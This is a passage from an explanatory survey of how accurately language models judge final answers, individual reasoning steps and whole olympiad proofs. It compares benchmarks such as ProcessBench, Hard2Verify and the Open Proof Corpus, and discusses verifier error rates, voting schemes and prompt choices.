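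A better verifier does not always bring larger gains. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, used as verifiers, raised accuracy by similar amounts on the easiest and hardest problems, and when the generator was strong. Neither raised it by more than about 10 points in those conditions. GPT-4o therefore had less of an advantage on hard problems and with strong generators, where users might most want help.

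Anyone using a verifier to filter a generator's answers should test it on that generator's errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the problem by giving each error its own probability of acceptance. The dangerous errors are those that the generator tends to make and the verifier nearly always accepts. These may be rare among random errors or another model's errors, so a verifier can do well when tested on those and still be a poor filter.

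### Reasoning models as verifiers

Most of the models in this experiment are small by current standards, and all date from 2025 or earlier. In the main tests, they also judged without the long reasoning that newer models write before they answer. When Zhou and colleagues additionally tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers in reasoning mode, hard problems still lowered TPR and strong generators still lowered TNR. Unlike in the main tests, these verifiers also caught more errors as problems got easier. Qwen3-235B, a larger model without long reasoning, showed the same two main effects.

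Reasoning can make judging far more accurate than the main results suggest. Shi and Jin trained a reasoning model to judge answers without a reference, and its accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, without this training, scored 80.9%. Shi and Jin had used the 2024 problems to choose the best version of their verifier, but it also reached about 96% on the 2025 problems by majority vote over many verdicts. It sometimes failed on problems that were not especially hard. For example, it misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions to a problem that the model that wrote the solutions got right in 67% of its attempts.

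As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with frontier reasoning models. The closest study is by Lu and colleagues, who tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They measured the gain from filtering when a model judged its own answers, those of its own family and those of other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers and most from judging those of other families. Older families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, gained something from judging their own answers.

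One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they solve problems. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1% to 2% of the older families' solutions. Such a phrase does not prove that the model actually checked its work. The other reason they give is that a verifier was more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled the verifier's own way of solving problems.

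Similarity between the verifier and the generator may also have contributed to the fall in true negative rate (TNR) from 0.68 to 0.17. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, came from the same developer as the strong generator, Qwen3-32B, while the weak generator came from a different one. Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because verifiers from other developers also missed more of the strong generators' errors.

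In studies from 2026, models still accept too many wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small models, 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best judges were acceptances of a wrong answer. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models score their own answers from 1 to 10, and the models often gave high scores to plausible but incorrect ones. When the models compared answers in pairs instead, their chosen answers' accuracy improved by up to 10% on competition mathematics and programming tasks. But a comparison shows only which answer looks better, so the model will still choose one even if all the candidates are wrong.

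### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In all of these experiments on mathematics, "correct" means that the final answer matches the reference, and some responses reach that answer through bad reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) compared two ways of counting solved problems when a model has 64 attempts at each. One requires at least one correct answer, and the other also requires a judge model to accept the reasoning behind it. For three Qwen2.5 models, the stricter count was 14 to 24 percentage points lower, depending on the model and the judge.

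Zhou and colleagues told verifiers to identify any mistakes in the response, but labeled each response by its final answer alone. A verifier that rejected a correct answer because it found a real flaw in the reasoning was therefore marked wrong. If more of the correct answers to hard problems are lucky ones, reached through flawed reasoning, then part of the fall in TPR on those problems comes from verifiers catching real flaws. Shi and Jin avoided this conflict by asking verifiers only whether the final answer was correct.

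Defective reference answers, like those that Wang and colleagues found, could also distort TNR. When the reference is wrong, a correct response is labelled "incorrect", and a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed an error. Strong generators give more of these correct responses, so their apparent errors would be the hardest to reject. The comparison of generators would also tend to include such problems, because it kept only those that every generator seemed to have got wrong at least once. At the rate Wang and colleagues found, defective answers would probably explain only a small part of the fall from 0.68 to 0.17.

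## Finding the wrong step in a solution

A step checker must name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. This can expose faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which a check of the final answer alone would miss.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give an example in which a small model looks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. In outline, its solution begins:

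0. Cosine repeats every 360°.
1. Subtracting 360° gives cos 568° = cos 208°.
2. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
3. Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

Step 2 is the first wrong step. The correct identity is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives n = 152. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, found the error by trying θ = 30°. The cosine of 30° is positive and the cosine of 150° is negative, so the identity in step 2 is false.

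### Two kinds of step checker

QwQ was a prompted critic, a general language model instructed to review a solution. A critic writes out its reasoning and then gives the number of the wrong step. A process reward model typically scores each step without explanation, and the first step that scores below a threshold counts as the first error.

Training a process reward model takes many labelled steps. People can write the labels, as they did for the PRM800K dataset, but this is slow. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, instead used labels made automatically by estimating how often a model that continues from a given step reaches the correct final answer. Steps that often lead to the correct answer get good labels.

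Such a label shows whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true. Zheng and colleagues point out that models often reach correct answers through faulty steps, and that the labels also depend on which model continues the solution. Their own process reward model, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, scored 56.5 on their test, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd.

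### ProcessBench and PRMBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems come from four public collections, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the first error in each solution. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three out of five annotators agreed.

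The annotators' experience is relevant to whether checking a solution is easier than solving the problem. They didn't have to solve the problems, but they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, and the team eventually gave them reference solutions. They were also less likely to agree on where an error was than to agree that a solution had none. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators were unanimous on 80% of the correct solutions and 48% of the flawed ones.

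Checking only the final answer misses flawed solutions, and it misses more of them on harder problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% were labeled as containing a wrong step on GSM8K, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the three.

ProcessBench scores are balanced F1, except that TNR here is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier correctly identifies the first wrong step. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. The best process reward model then available, Skywork-PRM-7B, scored 42.1 overall, with 70.8 on school arithmetic and 21.0 on Omni-MATH.

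Process reward models later improved, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 78.3 on ProcessBench. Progress since then seems to have been slow. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several process reward models on the same benchmark, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test whether models can judge each step of a solution. They used GPT-4o to insert eight kinds of error into correct solutions, including contradictions, missing conditions and circular reasoning. A ninth category contains correct alternative solutions. The test has 6,216 cases and 83,456 labelled steps. The best models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Thinking, scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people, although o1-mini was tested on only 394 of the cases. Some process reward models accepted almost every step. ReasonEval-7B recognised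 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones.

The team also had seven process reward models choose the best of eight answers to a problem, and the models' success at this was almost uncorrelated with their PRMBench scores. This is weak evidence, because the models' scores at choosing answers differed by only 2.4 points. A more basic problem, raised by Pandit and colleagues, is that planted faults may not resemble the mistakes models actually make. PRMBench also counts a redundant step as a fault, even if the step is true. Developers still use both tests, and *GPRM* (2026), which presents a new process reward model, describes them side by side.

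### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify in 2025 to test verifiers on errors made by the strongest models of the time. They took 80 problems from olympiads and similar contests, nearly half of them from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. The team removed unsuitable ones, leaving 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench.

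Grading one response took an annotator 90 minutes on average, and reviewing the grades took another 63. A step counted as incorrect if it was false, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier error. By this standard, 1,080 steps (58%) were correct. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 responses were correct throughout.

The team tested 29 verifiers on whole responses, on single steps and on locating the first error. These are the balanced F1 scores of six of them, with their TPR and TNR on single steps:

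| Verifier | Whole response | Single steps | First error | TPR, steps | TNR, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 89.5% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 18.4 | 2.5 | 98.4% | 10.1% |

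GPT-5 scored higher on whole responses than on steps because a verifier gets credit for rejecting a flawed response even if the step it objects to is sound. GPT-5's true negative rate therefore rose from 79% on steps to 94% on responses. Its true positive rate fell from 94% to 86%, since a correct response passes only if the verifier accepts every step.

A model can therefore reject a flawed response without finding the flaw. When GPT-5 judged each step, it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed responses, but the first step it marked wrong was the true first error in only 107 of those 148, going by the published rates. When Pandit and colleagues asked it directly which step was the first wrong one, it found the first error in 99 responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for locating the first error also rose, from 52.5 to 62.8, when it judged every step first, but some weaker models did worse with this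 approach.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The second score is imprecise. The team used 100 of the 200 responses to set the threshold, and the published rates imply that the score comes from the other 100, of which only 18 were fully correct. But the fall is too large to be due to chance. The model located only 28% of first errors (its TNR), so even a perfect TPR would give a score of only 44.

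With a score of 37.3, the model retained some ability to find errors, though far less than on ProcessBench. A verifier that guessed, answering "no error" half the time and otherwise picking one of nine steps at random, would score about 10. Pandit and colleagues describe 37.3 as well below random guessing, but they put guessing at 50, which suits yes-or-no questions rather than this task.

The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the fall to any one difference. Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger generators and more proofs, and it requires each step to be justified. Its solutions are also much longer, averaging about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 760 in the olympiad parts of ProcessBench (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning Jury*). The ProcessBench problems had been public for years, so models may have seen some of them in training.

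### What weak verifiers miss

As verifiers get weaker, the share of correct steps they accept (TPR) rises slightly towards 100%, while the share of wrong steps they catch (TNR) falls towards zero. The weak ones pass nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, but on Hard2Verify it located the first error in two of the 158 flawed responses.

Many of the missed errors are gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomial expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as identical and matched their coefficients. But different polynomials can be equal at a point, as x² and x are at x = 1. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted that proof too.

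How well a model caught errors also depended on which model wrote the solution, as it did when models judged final answers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged the steps in solutions from all three, and each caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most reliably. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had their lowest TNR on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini was worse at catching its own mistakes than those of the other two models.

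### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Verifiers did better when they reasoned for longer. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-120b's score on single steps from 61.5 to 74.6, and that of the smaller gpt-oss-20b from 59.7 to 70.9. Pandit and colleagues also tried taking the majority verdict on each step from up to 16 low-effort attempts by gpt-oss-20b, but the score hardly changed. They suggest that steps have to be checked in order, so thinking more about each one helps more than making several quick attempts.

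The majority rule may be part of the problem. If each of three independent attempts has a 40% chance of catching an error, a majority of them catches it 35% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. At least one of the three catches it 78% of the time.

Wang, Singh and colleagues' results fit this account. Three separate runs of gpt-oss-120b on Hard2Verify scored between 67 and 69 on single steps, and their majority vote scored 67. Counting a step as wrong if any run flagged it raised the score to 80. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini and caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but with more false alarms than a single run.

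Having the model first rewrite each proof as self-contained blocks, then check each block separately, reduced the false alarms. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. With eight runs, this method caught about as many wrong steps as reading the original proof and wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. In one solution, an earlier result was that a set could not contain both d and −d, but a later argument used it as if all the nonzero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The model detected the difference when the two statements were side by side in one block.

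Majority voting does help with the opposite mistake, rejecting correct work. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B look for the first error in each Hard2Verify solution. A majority vote over eight attempts raised its TPR from 78.6% to 92.1%, but its TNR only from 18.0% to 18.8%.

### Is checking a step easier than writing one?

Pandit and colleagues also directly compared checking with solving. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged the steps of their own solutions. For each response, the team compared the share of steps the model had written correctly (the solve rate) with the share on which its verdict agreed with the human label (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. The team concluded that checking tends to be easier than solving, and that verifiers may not need to be as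 powerful as the models they check.

The comparison favours checking from the start. Let s be the share of steps that are correct. A verifier agrees with the human label when it accepts a correct step or rejects a wrong one, so its rate of agreement is

v = s × TPR + (1 − s) × TNR.

A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, which gives v = s. It matches the solve rate without checking anything. To beat the solve rate, it only has to catch more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones, because

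v − s = (1 − s) × TNR − s × (1 − TPR).

The share of correct steps in Hard2Verify is s = 0.58. At that value, a poor verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.20 misses four out of five errors, but v is 0.551 + 0.084 = 0.635, more than five points above the solve rate. With the same TPR, any TNR above 0.07 would put v above the solve rate.

Llama-3.3-70B was almost useless for finding errors, but a generator that judged its own work with Llama's rates could have passed the test. Llama's rates on single steps give an agreement of 61%, above the 58% of steps that the three generators wrote correctly. Llama itself was not part of the comparison because it did not write those solutions.

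A checker can still score well on whole responses without telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct, so a checker that rejected all 72 would have been right 94% of the time.

The best verifiers do much more than accept every step. GPT-5's verdicts agreed with the human labels on 88% of steps, compared with 58% for accepting every step. It caught 79% of the wrong steps and rejected few of the correct ones. So GPT-5 could check a good deal of olympiad mathematics in 2025. We can't tell whether it found checking easier than solving, because its rates on the two tasks have no common scale.

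A model's TNR on its own wrong steps is better evidence, because these are errors it failed to avoid when writing. A high TNR on these steps, together with a high TPR, would mean that the model can recognise many of the mistakes it still makes. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is less encouraging, since it caught its own errors less often than those of the other two models.

### Steps built on an error

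In the cosine example, step 3 is cos(−28°) = cos 28°. This is true, but the solution needs it only because of the error in step 2. Zheng and colleagues thought it debatable whether such steps count as correct, and labelled only the first error. Pandit and colleagues count every step that depends on an error as wrong, because a contest solution must be correct throughout to earn full marks.

This choice greatly affects the scores. If step 3 of a ten-step solution is wrong and the later steps follow correctly from it, the strict rule counts eight steps as wrong, so the solve rate is 20%. If each later step were judged only on whether it follows from the steps before it, the solve rate would be 90%. The strict rule therefore lowers the solve rate, which makes it easier for the verification rate to exceed it.

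Counting steps that build on an error as wrong can also give the worse verifier a higher score. If step 3 contains the only original mistake and the seven steps after it depend on it, a verifier that flags only step 3 catches one of eight wrong steps, a true negative rate (TNR) of 12.5%. A verifier that accepts step 3 and rejects the seven later steps has a TNR of 87.5%. If the task is to locate the first error, the first verifier is better. Pandit and colleagues' prompt does tell verifiers to reject steps based on an error, so the first verifier did not follow the instructions, but it made no mathematical mistake.

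The 780 wrong steps in Hard2Verify come from 158 responses, an average of almost five each, and many presumably follow from the same original mistakes. A verifier that catches or misses one such mistake can therefore judge several steps correctly or incorrectly at once. But counting these later steps as wrong does not explain the low TNR of the weakest verifiers, since Llama-3.3-70B also failed to locate first errors.

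Other researchers have applied the same rule to ProcessBench. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) treats every step after the labelled error as wrong, but acknowledges that this may not match how reasoning works.

Locating the first error avoids the double counting, but a proof that omits a case may contain no false sentence to locate. Hard2Verify marked the conclusion of such a proof as the wrong step, so a verifier that flags the earlier step where the proof divides into cases gets no credit, even though it has found the flaw. Neither task accounts for how serious an error is, though some later benchmarks separate fatal errors from repairable ones.

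### Results from 2026

The top score on Hard2Verify has barely changed. *Reasoning Jury* reports that GPT-5.4, with the original prompt, scored 85.3 on single steps, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5 in 2025. The margin of error for GPT-5.4 is close to three points, so the difference isn't evidence of a decline.

Wang, Singh and colleagues tested other models only with their own longer prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects with quotations as evidence. With it, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. The change of prompt may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 83.1 in 2025. gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6 with the original prompt but between 65 and 69 with the new one, perhaps because the new prompt tells verifiers to discard objections that are not specific enough. With the new prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 62.5% of the wrong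 steps and GPT-5.4 flagged 82.8%.

The team also tested whether locating errors helps a model solve problems. Nemotron-3-super, an open model, wrote 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME, and a group of other models flagged defects in 877 of them. Of these, 57.6% had the right final answer. When Nemotron tried again given only the locations of the suspect steps, 71.2% were right, and when it also received an explanation of each defect, 76.2% were. The explanations clearly helped, but it is uncertain how much the locations did, because the team did not compare these results with a second attempt without feedback.

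*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* offers a partial explanation for why verifiers miss errors. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues had Qwen3-8B check the same flawed solutions many times and recorded its internal activity at the paragraph break just before it discussed the wrong step. They then computed the average difference in activity between attempts that caught the error and attempts that missed it. Adding activity in the direction of that difference made the model stricter.

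With the most effective setting, Qwen3-8B accepted a third fewer flawed solutions as correct on competition problems from ProcessBench. On one school problem, the model had accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The model was already able to find this error, and with the intervention it did the arithmetic and got the correct result, x + 59.

Pushing every verdict towards strictness also made the model reject more correct work. The team therefore trained a small classifier to predict whether a solution was sound, and used its prediction to push the verifier towards rejection, towards acceptance or not at all. With this method, FARE-20B, a model already trained as a verifier, raised its score for locating first errors in Hard2Verify from 41.5 to 51.1, and its true positive and true negative rates both rose.

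## Judging a whole proof as right or wrong

Many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to match, so a grader has to judge the whole argument. Testing such a grader requires labels from people who can read the proofs, and these labels are expensive. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, March 2025), experts graded models' full solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and found serious flaws. Six problems are too few to measure a verifier, and some of the same researchers later built a much larger collection.

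### How people labelled 5,062 proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems. Six models wrote the proofs, nearly a third of them by OpenAI's o4-mini. Most of the problems come from olympiads for school pupils, and their difficulty varies widely. The best model proved 18% of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist and 92% of those from the Irish olympiad. Across all six models, 43% of the proofs were valid.

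The 13 judges had all competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. They saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof, but not which model had written it. After several hundred proofs, they also began to see a list of possible flaws compiled by o4-mini, but no verdict. They agreed with o4-mini's separate verdicts about as often after this change as before it, which suggests that the lists did not bias them towards those verdicts.

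A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in an olympiad, so it could contain a small calculation error or miss an easy case. It failed if it left out heavy algebra, called a step trivial when it was not, or generalised from a pattern without proof. The short proof about n³ − n, with its one false step, would probably pass.

An error by DeepSeek-R1 is more serious. For positive numbers a, b and c with abc = 1, it tried to show that a certain sum is at least 2. It found that the sum is at least 3 − S/3, where S is another expression, and that S is at least 3. It concluded that the sum is at least 3 − 1 = 2. But a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so this bound is at most 2 and does not prove the inequality. The inequality is true, so a verifier that checked only the conclusion would have missed the error.

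The judges marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which suggests that human graders also tend to accept flawed work.

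### Right answers with invalid proofs

One part of the collection measures how often a correct final answer comes with a flawed proof. Dekoninck and colleagues asked models for full proofs of 112 problems from four answer-based contests held in 2025. They kept only the responses with the right answer and had the judges grade the arguments.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores for final answers. Also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by about 8 points and o3's by almost 30, to 59.5%. By these figures, roughly a third of o3's correct answers came with an invalid proof, compared with fewer than one in ten of Gemini's. On each of the four contests, the best model had a valid proof for between 93% and 100% of its correct answers. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems, and most common in geometry.

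An answer-based score is therefore an upper limit on how often a model can prove its answers, and two models that look equal on final answers can differ by 20 points when someone grades their proofs. The judges also rejected proofs that skipped too much, because a model that calls a step trivial may not know how to derive it, so these results don't mean that o3 guessed a third of its answers.

Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect model-written proofs in the collection included a statement that the problem was unsolved, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

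### Written and formal proofs in 2025

Dekoninck and colleagues also compared written proofs with formal ones on 114 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems with formal statements. They gave the models the final answer when a problem had one, because formal provers receive it too. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid proofs for almost 83% of the problems. The best formal prover had solved less than 8% of PutnamBench as of the paper's first version, in June 2025, and the best formal result was less than 19% as of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

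The two figures rest on different standards, since the judges accepted proofs with small errors, which Lean's kernel would reject. They are also out of date. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model, wrote formal proofs that passed for 33.5% of a set of graduate-level problems, and specialised provers have also improved.

### Models as judges of proofs

To test models as verifiers, Dekoninck and colleagues set aside 293 proofs. Each model received the problem, the proof and much the same grading rules as the human judges, but no official solution. The table shows how often some of the models agreed with the human labels, including on a separate set of 560 proofs from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates:

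| Judge | One verdict | Majority of five | One verdict, Putnam proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% | 83.6% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% | 70.9% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 75.0% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 71.3% | 72.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% | – |

A baseline that mostly guessed scored 53.2%. For comparison, two human judges agreed 90.4% of the time. GPT-5 and Grok 4 appear only in the later version of the paper. In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model tested.

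These percentages understate the best models a little, because some of the labels are wrong. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect verifier would score only 95%, and GPT-5's 89.3% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 94%, assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the human judges. If both tend to miss the same subtle errors, their shared mistakes count as agreement, and the true accuracy is lower. The results do not include separate rates for valid and invalid proofs, so they do not show whether a model such as GPT-4.1 accepted nearly every proof.

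The team made OPC-R1-8B, a small model, by training DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B on 1,733 labelled proofs and rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the human one. With a majority of five verdicts, it improved by 17 points and equalled Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Putnam proofs, which differ from most of its training data, its single verdicts were only 3 points better than the original model's, a difference within the margin of error. Much of what it learned may therefore apply only to school olympiads and the way the judges graded them.

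Three of the four models that the team compared were worst at judging their own proofs. For instance, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of those by the other three models. The fourth, Qwen3-235B, was most accurate on its own proofs. The 293 proofs were divided among several authors, so each figure rests on a small sample and a difference of a few points means little. But o3's result fits what Pandit and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro on single steps.

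### Choosing among several proofs

An unreliable verifier can still be useful, because a user can ask for many proofs and have it pick the most promising one. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of difficult olympiad problems, then grade them either as correct or incorrect or with a mark from 0 to 7. A single proof was valid 26% of the time. When the team kept a proof that did well under either kind of grading, it was valid 36% of the time.

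The gain would be much larger if filtering worked equally well on every problem. o4-mini judges its own proofs with 81.3% accuracy. If it accepted 81% of its valid proofs and rejected 81% of its invalid ones, and each proof had a 26% chance of being valid, then 60% of the accepted proofs would be valid. One likely reason for the shortfall is that valid proofs cluster on the easier problems. Filtering cannot help on a problem where all eight attempts fail.

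Comparing proofs in pairs worked better. In the most thorough version, o4-mini compared every proof with every other, which takes 28 comparisons for eight proofs. The team then fitted a rating r to each proof, using a model in which proof i beats proof j with probability 1 / (1 + exp(rⱼ − rᵢ)). The proof with the highest rating was valid 47% of the time. A knockout tournament, which needs only seven comparisons, did about 3 points worse. Selection by verdict or mark stopped improving after about five proofs, while ranking kept improving. On the full set of 152 problems, the most thorough version gained 17 points.

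### Small and large verifiers

The good results of an 8-billion-parameter judge raise the question of how capable a verifier has to be. Naik and colleagues studied this in April 2026 with two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The models judged olympiad-level proofs from three collections with human grades, again without a reference solution or marking scheme.

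In two of the collections, a proof counted as correct only if it earned the full 7 points. The rules of the Open Proof Corpus would also count a proof worth 5 or 6 points as valid, so accuracy figures from the two studies are not comparable.

Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. The smaller models did worse than the frontier models almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs. On average, they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, while the rates at which the two groups rejected valid proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

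The smaller models' self-consistency was also up to 25 points lower. Across repeated runs, Qwen3.5-35B changed its verdict on almost a quarter of the proofs in one collection.

The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A prompt that asked for a strict check of each step lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort by 27.3 points, more than twice the difference between the best and worst models. Under this prompt, the models accepted very few flawed proofs but rejected many valid ones. Naik and colleagues suspect that a verifier reading one step at a time misses how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

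### What better prompts can recover

A small model that accepts a flawed proof may be unable to detect the error or may not have checked for it. Naik and colleagues examined 140 flawed proofs to find out which. GPT-5 Mini, given the reference solution and marking scheme, described the error in each. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, then wrote and revised general prompts until gpt-oss-120b found nearly every error with at least one of them. A prompt got credit only if the model's objection matched GPT-5 Mini's description, so a prompt could not succeed just by making the model reject every proof.

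Across the resulting 12 prompts, gpt-oss-120b found 137 of the 140 errors. No single prompt found nearly as many, and the strictest found 108. One of the most effective prompts used the model's habit of filling gaps itself, by telling it to repair the proof and to reject any proof that needed repair.

This is good evidence that gpt-oss-120b could recognise most of the errors it had been accepting. The evidence for the other small models is mixed. With the same prompts, gpt-oss-20b rejected 137 of the 140 proofs, but Qwen3.5-35B rejected only 90. About 15% of each model's objections did not match the described error. A model wrote the error descriptions, and the researchers inspected 15 of them.

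Catching every error with at least one of 12 prompts is also easier than telling valid proofs from flawed ones, because some of these prompts rejected more than a third of the valid proofs. The team therefore searched again for a set of prompts that would judge both valid and flawed proofs well. The resulting method uses 12 calls to the model, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it.

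On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Its balanced accuracy was then higher than that of both frontier models. The improvement depended on the variety of prompts. Merging them into one long prompt was little better than using an ordinary prompt, and repeating the best single prompt 12 times also fell short of the full set.

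The comparison somewhat favours the small models, since each had 12 calls with tuned prompts, while the frontier models had one call with a standard prompt. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how often a model accepts flawed proofs. On IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 graded proofs, gpt-oss-120b with the full set of prompts accepted 14% of the flawed proofs, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, while GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%. GPT-5.2 was therefore a much safer verifier for someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong proofs, even though the small models' prompts had been tuned on some proofs from this collection.

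### Does a checker have to be able to solve the problem?

Naik and colleagues conclude that checking olympiad proofs does not require a frontier model. Results from the Open Proof Corpus also suggest that solving and checking are partly separate skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the models at proving the Putnam problems, but the least accurate of the six that judged Putnam proofs. Training an 8-billion-parameter model only on verdicts made it a much better judge of school olympiad proofs.

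A verifier may still need some of the knowledge required to solve the problem, and a reference solution can supply it. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave models a reference solution with each proof from IMO-GradingBench and counted 6 or 7 points as a pass. On a sample of 200 proofs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. Rejecting every proof would have scored 71.5%. Over four runs, gpt-oss-120b averaged 85.1%, so the three models were about equal, but gpt-oss-120b cost about a hundredth as much per proof as Claude.

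Grayzel takes the absence of a gap as a sign that the reference spares the judge some work. The figures for all 1,000 proofs support this. They imply that gpt-oss-120b, in a single call with the reference, accepted 89% of the valid proofs and rejected 82% of the invalid ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 85%. In Naik and colleagues' study, the model needed 12 calls to reach 86% on the same collection without a reference. The pass marks and reasoning settings differed, so the comparison is only approximate.

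None of this shows that a model can reliably check a proof of a problem it cannot solve. Naik and colleagues did not report whether each verifier could solve the problems it judged, and even a small model may be able to solve many of them. Olympiad problems are also widely published with their solutions, so a verifier may have seen the official proof in training and could use it as a reference. A direct test would use problems that are new to the verifier and compare its true positive and true negative rates on the problems it can solve with those on the problems it cannot.

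## Grading olympiad proofs with partial credit

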